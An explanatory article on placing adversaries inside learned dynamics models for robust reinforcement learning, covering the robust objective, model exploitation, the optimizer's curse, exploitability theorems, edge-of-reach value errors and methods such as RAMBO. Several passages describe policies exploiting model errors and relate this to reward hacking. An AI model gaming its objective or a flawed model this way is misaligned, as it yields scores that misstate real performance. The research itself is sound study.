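# Keeping an adversary plausible inside a learned dynamics model

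## Learned dynamics models and the adversary inside them

A learned dynamics model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts how a system will change from one moment to the next. Engineers train it on recordings of the system's states, the controller's actions, and the states that followed. They can then train and test controllers on the model's predictions, which costs less than running the real system and can't damage it. Some researchers also place an adversary inside the model, a second program that alters the predicted events to make the controller perform badly. The theory is that a controller that performs well despite these changes will also handle bad luck and changed conditions. This assumes that the altered events could really occur. But a learned model returns a prediction for any input, even a physically impossible one, so researchers have to limit what the adversary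 can change.

### A hopping robot

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A simulated one-legged robot is enough to explain it. The full specification is on the *Hopper* page of the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of test environments. The robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, with a motorised hinge at each of the three joints, and it moves in a flat two-dimensional world. Its state is a list of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. An action is a list of three torques, one per hinge, and the controller picks a new one every 0.008 seconds. The reward at each step is one point for still being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.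 It ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which in practice means the robot has fallen.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below one. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. On the Hopper, the same factor puts nearly two thirds of the total weight on the next 100 steps, which is less than a second of hopping.

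The value function gives the expected return from any state under a given policy. A Hopper upright in mid-stride has a high value, while one that leans at 0.19 radians and is still tipping has a value near zero because the rewards are about to stop. Adversaries commonly use this function to shift the predicted next state towards low-value states.

### From recordings to imagined rollouts

A learned model reduces the amount of real experience needed to train a policy. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a Hopper policy with the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time operation. Several later methods build on theirs, MBPO (model-based policy optimization). MBPO runs the current policy in the real environment and stores every transition (state, action, reward and next state). A neural network then learns to predict the reward and next state from the state and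 action. For the Hopper, the network takes fourteen numbers as input (eleven for the state and three torques for the action) and returns the mean and variance of a bell curve for each of the twelve quantities it predicts. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the observed rewards and next states as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log p_θ(s′, r | s, a) over the stored transitions, where s′ is the next state and r the reward.

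To unroll the model, the program starts from a stored state, applies the policy to get an action, draws a next state and a reward from the bell curves, and repeats the process from that next state. After k rounds it has an imagined rollout of k steps, made without moving a robot. The policy trains on many of these rollouts.

From the second step on, the model's input is its own earlier output, so small one-step errors add up and the trajectory drifts away from reality (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025, *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Janner and colleagues saw this drift on the Hopper with no adversary present. They recorded a 450-step hop in the simulator that stood in for the real world, then played the same actions through the model 1,000 times. The rollouts spread further and further apart, and the regular wave of the hopping motion became hard to recognise.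 Rollouts were still accurate enough to use at 200 steps but not at 500. The best policies came from much shorter rollouts, which grew from 1 step to 15 during training.

A model that predicts camera images, or a compressed code for them (a latent state), is usually called a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name more broadly, for any learned predictor of what actions lead to, and distinguishes planning with such a model, training a policy on its imagined experience, and using it to evaluate a policy. Some of these models are now large. DreamerV4, described in *Reinforcement Learning*, learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, and its developers could then train a policy entirely on imagined experience.

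Wang and colleagues also distinguish learned models from physics simulators, and the difference explains much of the trouble with adversaries. A simulator built from equations may come with stated conditions under which the equations hold, whereas a learned model is reliable where its training data were good and for some unknown, undocumented distance beyond.

### What the adversary is for

Ordinary imagined rollouts train a policy on what usually happens under the recorded conditions, and the resulting policies are often brittle. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, attribute the failures to small deviations from the training conditions that accumulate into large ones. An adversary can introduce such deviations during training. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial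 Auxiliary Model*, added a second network to MBPO that shifts the model's predictions. This network is trained to produce next states of low value while staying close to the original prediction.

They then found that the second network had learned to make the Hopper's torso rotate faster, slow its thigh and leg hinges, and lower its forward speed. These changes seem only to make the robot harder to control. Policies trained against this network held up better than plain MBPO in most of the tests, which varied the Hopper's torso mass and friction and the corresponding settings of two other robots. The results are encouraging but not conclusive, because each method had only three training runs. Foffano and colleagues seek the same benefit by instead steering a generative model towards imagined trajectories from the worst fraction of outcomes and training the policy on those.

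A designer can also use the adversary to test a policy before deployment, without changing the policy. If a robot arm drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill, and a handful of imagined videos may all show a clean landing. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches a video world model for outcomes in which the contents spill. The share of real failures that the evaluation caught rose from 54% to 94%. Using the results to favour safer actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

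The remaining use of an adversary is to make a program cautious. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has only recorded data and cannot test untried actions, so pessimistic methods lower their estimates where the data are thin, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One way to do this is to let an adversary choose the dynamics. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) traces this idea to a 2021 framework by Uehara and Sun, in which the policy plays against a hostile dynamics model. The same caution can be added to a robot already in use, without retraining. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026), the program compares candidate plans at each step by simulating them in the learned model while an adversary shifts every predicted state towards a lower value. It then acts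 on the plan that does best despite these shifts.

In all of these cases, the designer supplies the adversary, which acts only on predictions. An outside attacker instead alters the camera images that reach a deployed world model, so the agent acts on a false picture while the physical scene stays the same. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks such attacks across four agents and 20 simulated tasks.

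### The robust objective

Most of this work starts from one formula, which Herremans and colleagues spell out at greater length and which shortens to this:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P)$$

J(π, P) is the average discounted return that policy π collects in a world with dynamics P. The minimum is taken over a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics and gives the policy's return in the world where it does worst. The maximum is taken over policies and gives the best of these worst-case returns. The formula describes a game between the policy and an adversary that chooses the dynamics, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Programs often solve it by improving the policy and the adversary in turn.

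The list 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. Some invented returns for the Hopper show how much hangs on it.

| Dynamics | Fast gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Torso as in the recordings | 3,400 | 2,600 |
| Torso somewhat heavier | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Torso much heavier | 900 | 2,200 |

The two gaits have the same average. The robust objective depends only on the lowest number in each column, which is 900 for the fast gait and 2,200 for the careful one, so it favours the careful gait. If the set held only the first row, it would favour the fast one. If the set also included a fourth row, for a world in which the torso sinks through the floor on the first step whatever the policy does, both gaits would have a minimum of roughly zero and the objective would no longer favour either. Kim and Sreenath make the general point that policies are fragile when optimised for the fitted model alone and overly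 pessimistic when optimised for every possible model.

The designer defines the set around a nominal model, typically as everything within a chosen distance of it. Ideally, that distance would be measured from the real dynamics, but these are unknown, so methods that use a learned model measure it from the fitted model instead. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge this substitution in their 2024 paper. It matters little where the fitted model is accurate, but where the model is wrong, the set is centered on the wrong dynamics.

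A common simplifying assumption, called rectangularity, widens the set further. It keeps the mathematics tractable by letting the adversary choose separately for each state and action. The adversary may then make a Hopper's torso heavy on landing and light on take-off, although a real robot's torso weighs the same throughout.

### Familiar states and unfamiliar ones

A state is in distribution if it resembles the data the model was trained on, and out of distribution otherwise. The state has to resemble the data as a whole, not only in each of its values. For example, a Hopper with an upright torso, a perfectly straight leg and a torso height of 0.8 metres is out of distribution, even though each value is unremarkable on its own and 0.8 metres is above the height at which the robot counts as fallen. Gymnasium starts the robot with a straight leg at a height of about 1.25 metres, so at 0.8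 metres the foot would be about 40 centimetres under the floor. The training data does not contain this state, but the network will still predict a mean and a variance for the next state, as it does for any other state.

The variance measures randomness in the environment, such as whether the contents of the dropped bag spill, so it doesn't serve as a warning. More recordings of dropped bags would improve the estimate of how often they spill, but the outcome of any particular drop would remain uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, and more data would remove it. To estimate it, Janner and colleagues train several networks on different resamplings of the same recordings. Each network's variance represents the randomness, while disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, since networks that fit the same transitions equally well can still differ where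 there were no transitions to fit.

A designer wants the adversary to produce plausible states, meaning states the real environment could reach, and usually judges this by whether a state is in distribution, meaning similar to the recorded data. But a Hopper carrying a load it never carried in the recordings may pass through states that are possible and still out of distribution, and the adversary was added to prepare the policy for such conditions. If the adversary is confined strictly to familiar states, the policy can learn little from it that the recordings did not already provide. An unconstrained adversary, however, will find impossible states that the model allows, such as one with the Hopper's foot below the floor.

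An unconstrained adversary can be rewarded for producing impossible events, because its score rises as the policy's return falls and includes no term for whether an event could happen. A heavy torso that exposes a real weakness and a torso that sinks through the floor both count as successes, and the sinking torso may well score higher because physics doesn't limit it. A policy trained on impossible events loses performance by guarding against them, and a stress test built on them leads engineers to look for a fault that does not exist. This is a form of model exploitation, in which optimisation succeeds because the model is wrong.

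Herremans and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2026 experiments on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Their cautious planner made the arm more robust than the original policy did when a rule cut rollouts short wherever the networks disagreed too much. Without the rule, the planner did worse than the original policy. The adversary was probably not the only cause, since the planner also tries actions that the original policy would not have taken, and those lead away from the recordings too.

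## Why optimisation inside a learned model finds its errors

Training lowers a dynamics model's average error over the recorded data. A policy or an adversary then searches the trained model for the highest or lowest return. A predicted return can be extreme because the outcome really is that good or bad, or because the model is wrong. The search does not distinguish between these cases, so searching harder finds more of the model's errors.

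Suppose an engineer has 1,000 Hopper policies that would each earn exactly 2,500 points on the real robot. The model's prediction for each policy is off by a random amount, with no bias and a standard deviation of 100 points. The predictions average 2,500, so the model passes any test of average accuracy. But the highest predicted return will be about 2,820 points, and the extra 320 are all error. With only ten policies, the excess would be about 150.

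Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) looked for it in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* by using a learned model to pick the best policy from pools of different sizes. On a simulated two-legged walker, the loss from trusting the model's top choice grew by three quarters as the pool went from 8 policies to 32. On a simulated cheetah, the loss didn't grow because the model's top choice was nearly right in every pool.

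Errors cause more trouble when a policy is optimised inside a learned model than when they are random and the options are a fixed list. Training penalises the model's errors only where there are recordings, so errors tend to be larger elsewhere. The policy's actions determine which states the model has to predict from, so optimisation can move towards those larger errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the policy produces unfamiliar states and actions at which the model wrongly predicts next states that lead to higher returns. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adds that offline learning makes this worse because no new data will correct the mistake.

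### Errors that flatter and errors that condemn

A standard identity, which Ariq and Ahmad use in their analysis, gives the exact link between one-step errors and the error in a policy's return:

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\,\hat b^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big]$$

J is the real return and Ĵ is the return the model predicts. b̂ is the model's error at one step, measured in value. It equals the real reward minus the predicted one, plus γ times the same difference in the average value of the next state. The average of b̂ is taken over the states and actions the policy visits in the real environment, with later visits counting for less. If the model overstates value by 0.1 points per step along the policy's path, it overstates the return by 10 points when γ = 0.99.

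An error in the next state matters here only if it changes the predicted value. For example, a model can misplace the Hopper's foot by a centimetre without effect if the predicted value stays the same. The average is taken over the states the policy visits, so changing the policy changes which errors matter.

Policy training raises Ĵ, so it favours places where b̂ is negative and the model overestimates the return, while an adversary lowers Ĵ and so favours places where b̂ is positive and the model underestimates it. In the invented example, an adversary with 1,000 possible changes, all harmless on the real robot, would find one that appears to cut the return to about 2,180.

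An engineer notices a flattering error when the policy runs on the real robot and earns less than predicted. A condemning error can go unnoticed, because a policy that has given up speed to guard against a torso sinking through the floor just looks careful.

### The fireballs

The best-known case of exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent to play Take Cover, a scenario built on the video game Doom. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the agent dodges them by moving left and right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

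The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely on these predictions.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from shooting during some rollouts. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it. Moving has neither effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states away from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They called the policy "adversarial" because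 it fooled the model, but it came from ordinary training for a high score, without a separate adversary.

The researchers used randomness to address this. The prediction network outputs a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the program samples from that range. The imagined game is almost deterministic at a low temperature, but at a high one the fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The ± figures give the spread.

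| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

Anyone choosing by imagined score alone would have picked the controller trained at 0.10, which did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The controller with the best real score scored lower in the imagined game than in the real one.

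The extinguished fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the low-temperature rows, because the agent's own movements caused the error. At a temperature of 0.10, the model could not produce fireballs whatever the agent did, so the controller was learning in a game without danger and had no error to find.

Raising the temperature acts like a crude adversary. It makes the imagined game harder everywhere, so the controller can't rely on any one quirk of the model. But it can also lower real performance, as pessimism usually does. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score dropped to 753, although it varied much less from game to game. Real games were needed to show that 1.15 was the better setting.

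Optimisation still finds errors in larger models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp and lift a box inside a video world model with 1.4 billion parameters. They deliberately used reinforcement learning to find policies that exploited errors in the world model or the learned reward to get high returns. They then ran those policies on the real robot to collect data where the world model was weak, and retrained the model. They did seven rounds of this for the humanoid.

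### Reversed rankings

Control engineers wrote about policies exploiting uncertain models as early as the 1990s, but "model exploitation" became a set phrase only after the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Janner and colleagues. Researchers usually formalise it as an overestimated return. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, who trace this history, propose a definition based on rankings. Take the real dynamics T, a learned model T′, and a set of policies. The pair is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

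$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

In words, π is better in reality, but π′ is better in the model. A model that understates every return by 500 points isn't exploitable in this sense, because it still puts the policies in the right order. A model with tiny errors can be exploitable if it reverses the order of two nearly equal policies.

Their main theorem covers any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, two dynamics models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial. Equivalent models rank all policies identically, and a trivial model gives every policy the same return. So if neither model is trivial, a learned model that doesn't reproduce the real ranking exactly over the whole set gets at least one pair of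 policies backwards.

Part of this is true by definition, since two models that rank policies differently must differ on some pair. The theorem also rules out the case where all the differences are ties, with two policies having equal returns in one model and unequal returns in the other. The proof compares how the two models' returns change as the policy changes. If some small adjustment raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies just before and just after it form a reversed pair. If no adjustment does this anywhere in the open subset, both returns always rise and fall together there. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to every policy, and the models are equivalent.

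The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning those whose return is within a margin ε of the best. A policy well inside that margin stays inside after any small enough adjustment, so the set contains an open subset. The theorem also applies to policies that are almost deterministic. If the margin refers to real returns, a reversal between two policies within it loses at most ε in real return. But training inside a model produces policies that are near-optimal in the model, which doesn't limit the real loss in this way.

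Model exploitation is closely related to reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the reward function the designer wrote down but badly on what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 by the same kind of reversal, with two reward functions in place of two dynamics models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, by constructing a new reward function that rewards whatever π′ does more often than π. Some cases of reward hacking, however, can't be rewritten as model exploitation. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing the left button, another rewards pressing the right one, and neither depends on the state. The two disagree completely, but a policy can't exploit errors in the dynamics model because the dynamics don't affect the return.

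The results are less clear for finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, an imperfect but unhackable substitute for the true reward exists for any finite list. The 2026 team found no matching guarantee for dynamics models, and gave a counterexample with two states and three policies. In that example, every possible dynamics model ranks the three policies in the same order, so nobody could exploit any of the models. The counterexample shows that the general guarantee fails, but it does not show that exploitation is unavoidable on short lists.

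A larger limitation is that the theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. The Hopper's state is eleven continuous numbers, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover it, and the researchers leave the extension to later work. The theorem also guarantees only that a reversed pair exists, without showing how large the reversal is or giving any reason to think that training will find it.

If an adversary's changes depend only on the current state and action, the learned model plus those changes is another dynamics model, and it too will reverse some policy rankings. Robust training uses adversaries to cause such reversals deliberately, as when a much heavier torso makes the careful Hopper gait rank above the fast one. The definition of exploitability doesn't distinguish reversals that could really happen from those that couldn't.

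### How common reversals are

A learned model may put only a few pairs of policies in the wrong order. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies in the environment itself for each of two simulated tasks, then used a learned model to rank them from 500-step rollouts. Kendall's τ between the model's ranking and the real one (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.962 on the cheetah and 0.800 on the walker, which means about 2% and 10% of pairs were in the wrong order. Errors that the policies share partly cancel when their predicted returns are compared, so a model can get every return wrong and still rank the policies well.

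Those policies had never trained against the model. When the researchers trained ten of them per task for 500 further steps inside it, their average real return fell by 22 points on the cheetah and 29 on the walker. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 329 to 150, while its predicted return stayed at about 372.

Unlike in the fireball example, the predicted returns fell on average, though by less than the real ones. Further training damaged the policies, but the model's predictions mostly did not reflect this. Training also did not produce the inflated scores that exploitation usually brings, so a check for suspiciously high predictions would have missed the damage. The experiment covers two tasks and few policies, so it can't show which pattern is more common.

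### How far ahead a model is safe

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues also ask how to avoid large ones. They call a pair of models ε-exploitable if the two disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in both directions. They then derive the longest planning horizon at which this cannot happen:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

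Horizon means the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that significantly affect the total discounted reward. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The model error δ is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same next-step event.

If the tolerance ε is set to 1, the largest reward a single step can give, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 gives 101, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. A designer who uses the common γ = 0.99 needs an error of about 0.0001.

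The derivation takes two steps. A known result, the simulation lemma, caps the amount B by which the model can misjudge any policy. With h for the effective horizon,

$$B = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

A reversal of more than ε in both directions requires two misjudgements that add up to more than 2ε, so it can't happen while B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

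A small example reaches the limit exactly. A robot on a ledge earns one point per step, and nothing after it slips off. In reality, action A never slips and action B slips with probability 0.01 per step, but the model swaps the two probabilities. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A earns 11 points in reality and 10 in the model, and always choosing B earns 10 in reality and 11 in the model.

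Most models should do better than this worst case. In two examples the researchers computed with γ = 0.9, the formula allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

The formula is more useful as a warning than as a planning tool, because δ is a maximum over all states and actions. A single badly predicted state can push δ towards 1, and at δ = 1 the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only two steps. A network that was never trained on states with the Hopper's foot below the floor will predict many of them badly. The problem is worse in continuous state spaces, where two deterministic predictions that differ slightly have a total variation distance of 1.

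The obvious response is to count the model's error only in the states where the program uses it. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of this kind on how far the model can overestimate a policy's return. The bound depends on the worst error inside the region where rollouts stay, however bad the model is elsewhere. The two results suggest that keeping an adversary among familiar states reduces the relevant error and so lengthens the horizon over which its findings can be trusted. This is an inference that neither paper proves for an adversary, and it fails if the model predicts badly in some states that look familiar.

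Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, call exploitation of a learned model's errors essentially unavoidable, but say that in practice it concentrates where epistemic uncertainty is high. Their running example is an imagined route through a maze that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a valid route takes seven. In one maze they mapped, the pretrained model's uncertainty was high in the regions where it made errors.

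### When the value function is at fault

Keeping rollouts inside a familiar region usually means keeping them short, and short rollouts cause a problem unrelated to the dynamics model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem causes many of the failures blamed on model error.

The trouble starts with how these methods learn the value function, written Q(s, a) here because it also depends on the action. The program doesn't wait for the end of an episode to correct an estimate. It uses the estimate for the next state instead, a practice called bootstrapping:

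$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

Suppose every rollout starts from a recorded Hopper state and lasts five steps, and a certain deep forward lean takes at least five steps to reach from any recorded state. The lean can then appear only at the end of a rollout. The program uses the lean's value to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the lean's own value, because no rollout continues from there. If the network gives the lean a value of 9,000, nothing corrects it. That value spreads back to earlier states, and training shifts the policy towards the lean. Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach" for states that a rollout can reach on its last step but that no policy can reach sooner.

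One test removed model error altogether by replacing the learned model in MOBILE, a leading offline method, with the benchmark simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. If model error were the whole problem, scores should have risen. Instead, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one Hopper dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on one walker dataset. Scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets, although they barely changed on two of the three half-cheetah datasets. MOBILE normally subtracts a penalty where its networks disagree, but with perfect dynamics they don't disagree, so the penalty vanishes. The same happens to the other methods that rely on such penalties, so the result counts against all of them.

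Sims and colleagues support this in two ways. First, when they trained with a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values grew past 10 billion. Inflated rewards could explain that only if the model predicted about 100 million points per step, but its predicted rewards were close to the true ones on the three datasets they checked (for example, 4.89 against 5.01). Second, training collapsed in the same way in a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, fixed the collapse.

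"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the usual penalties work partly by accident, because states where the networks disagree and edge-of-reach states both tend to be far from the data. The correlation between one such penalty and the paper's measure of untrained values was only moderate, between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets. The paper's method ignores model uncertainty and takes the lowest estimate from several value functions. With perfect dynamics, it scored 107.2 and 103.5 on the Hopper and walker medium-expert datasets, where MOBILE scored 6.1 and 7.7.

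The test proves that training can fail without any model error, but not that model error is harmless. Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem and note that models for the standard benchmarks are unusually accurate. In the fireball example, the controller exploited the model's own errors. Ha and Schmidhuber selected the controller by evolutionary search for how long it survived in the imagined game. It had no value function, so faulty bootstrapping could not have been the cause.

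Later work supports the bootstrapping argument, but it also shows that errors in the dynamics model still matter. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis and argues for long rollouts, contrary to the usual advice to keep them short. The value estimate at the end of a rollout counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps and less than 1% after 500. The method has no uncertainty penalty and often runs rollouts of several hundred steps, ending each one only where the networks disagree too much. Making that cut-off stricter shortened the rollouts and lowered the average score on twelve locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, because values were overestimated. The long rollouts also needed a change to the network's design, without which prediction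 errors exploded within about ten steps.

In work with adversaries, the value function deserves at least as much suspicion as the dynamics model, because many adversaries use it to decide which way to push. If the values at the end of short rollouts are untrained, the adversary may push towards states wrongly valued as bad while the policy trains towards states wrongly valued as good, even if the dynamics model has no errors. Where a simulator exists, researchers can separate the two faults by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics, as Sims and colleagues did. If the policy still fails after training on the true dynamics, a better dynamics model will not fix it.

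## Choosing what the adversary may change

An adversary inside a learned model can shift the state the model has just predicted, alter the model's weights, or pick which of several networks predicts the next step. With a video model, it can also choose the random noise the model turns into frames. Designers usually limit the size of these changes, but that alone does not keep the resulting states plausible.

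### Moving the predicted state

The simplest adversary changes only the model's predictions. The model predicts a next state s̄′, the adversary adds a small vector δ, and the rollout continues from s̄′ + δ. The designer caps the magnitude of δ. For the Hopper, δ has eleven entries, one for each entry in the state.

In the robust objective, the adversary chooses among whole sets of dynamics, which looks much harder than choosing a push. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, connect the two. They measure the distance between two predictions by the cheapest way of turning one into the other, much as a builder might price the work of shovelling a pile of sand into a new shape:

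$$\mathrm{OTC}(\bar P,P)=\inf_{\nu}\int d(\bar s',s')\,d\nu(\bar s',s'),\qquad \mathcal P^{s,a}=\{P:\ \mathrm{OTC}(\bar P,P)\le\epsilon\}$$

P̄ is the original prediction for one state and action, and P is an altered prediction. The transport plan ν lists how much probability moves from each state s̄′ to each state s′, d measures the size of each move, and the infimum selects the plan with the smallest average d. The uncertainty set contains every P for which this smallest average is at most ε. Under mild conditions, Queeney and colleagues prove that the adversary can find the worst P in this set by moving the sampled next states directly, as long as the average d of the moves stays within ε.

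This set also works for models that predict a single next state with no spread, because the transport cost grows with the distance between the original and altered predictions. The more common Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence becomes infinite if the altered prediction gives any probability to a state that the original rules out, so for these models any change would exceed the limit.

Because the limit applies to the average move, a single move can be large. Suppose the model gives ten equally likely next states and the limit is 0.01. The adversary may move all ten by 0.01, or move one by 0.1 and leave the other nine alone. Restricting every next state to a ball of radius 0.01 would rule out the second option, although *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* presents the two constraints as equivalent. The ball is the safer choice for plausibility because it caps every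 move.

Herremans and colleagues use a ball in their 2026 planner. The adversary follows the slope of the learned value function V downhill and scales the push back whenever it leaves the ball:

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_\rho\!\left(\delta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla V(\bar s'+\delta)}{\lVert\nabla V(\bar s'+\delta)\rVert}\right),\qquad \mathrm{Proj}_\rho(\delta)=\delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\rho}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)$$

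Here ρ is the radius of the ball and α is the step size. For example, with two state entries, ρ = 0.06, α = 0.05 and a slope that points along (−0.6, 0.8), the first step gives δ = (0.03, −0.04), which has length 0.05 and stays inside the ball. The second gives (0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.10, so the projection shrinks it to (0.036, −0.048). One to three steps were always enough in the experiments.

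The update divides the value function's gradient by its norm, so only the gradient's direction affects the push. The push can therefore be full size even where the value function is almost flat and the gradient is mostly noise.

Other methods do not use the gradient. *MICRO* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest value among a set of states around each imagined next state and uses it to update the value function. It leaves recorded transitions unchanged because they were actually observed. The dynamics model stays fixed, so the method needs less computation than retraining the model against the policy.

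The function d also lets a designer build in some knowledge of the system. Queeney and colleagues measure each push as a percentage of the change about to happen. If a Hopper's torso was going to drop by 10 millimetres, a 2% push makes it drop by 10.2. The adversary cannot move an entry of the state that was not going to change. They tested this on five simulated tasks with safety limits, with pushes averaging 2%. The resulting policies met the safety limit in 87% of test cases, against 51% for ordinary safe training, and earned slightly more reward on average. However, their adversary altered transitions from the training environment itself, and only to compute values. No rollout continued from an altered state, so the pushes could not build up.

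### Retraining the model against the policy

The adversary can also be the model itself. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned this idea into a practical method for offline learning. Their version of the robust objective sets a condition on the model:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat T\in\mathcal M_D} V^\pi_{\hat T},\qquad \mathcal M_D=\Big\{\hat T:\ \mathbb E_{D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_{\mathrm{MLE}},\hat T)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}$$

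T̂_MLE is the model that best fits the recordings D, and TV is the total variation distance. RAMBO replaces the condition with a penalty and trains the model's weights φ to minimise

$$L_\phi=\lambda V^\pi_\phi-\mathbb E_{D}\big[\log \hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for making the policy do badly, and the second rewards it for fitting the recordings. To lower the policy's value, the program runs the policy in the model and compares each predicted outcome with the value function's estimate. It then adjusts the model to make outcomes better than the estimate less likely and worse ones more likely. The program alternates these model updates with updates to the policy.

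The condition is an average over the recordings, so it doesn't restrict the model elsewhere. Rigter and colleagues intend the model to fit the data and be pessimistic outside it, so that the policy learns to stay close to what the data covers. An impossible event can serve this purpose well. If the simulated Hopper sinks through the floor whenever it tries something unfamiliar, the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar actions. But such an event doesn't show an engineer how the real robot fails, so a method designed for caution may be a poor choice for stress testing.

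On D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets, RAMBO scored a total of 826 over twelve robot datasets, where 100 on each is roughly expert performance. The best earlier method scored 773. Without the adversarial term, RAMBO's total fell to 694. Some of its lead came from testing three settings in the environment and keeping the best. When a rule chose the setting using only offline information, the total was 786. RAMBO did badly on maze tasks, scoring 67 over six datasets, while a method that uses no dynamics model scored 378.

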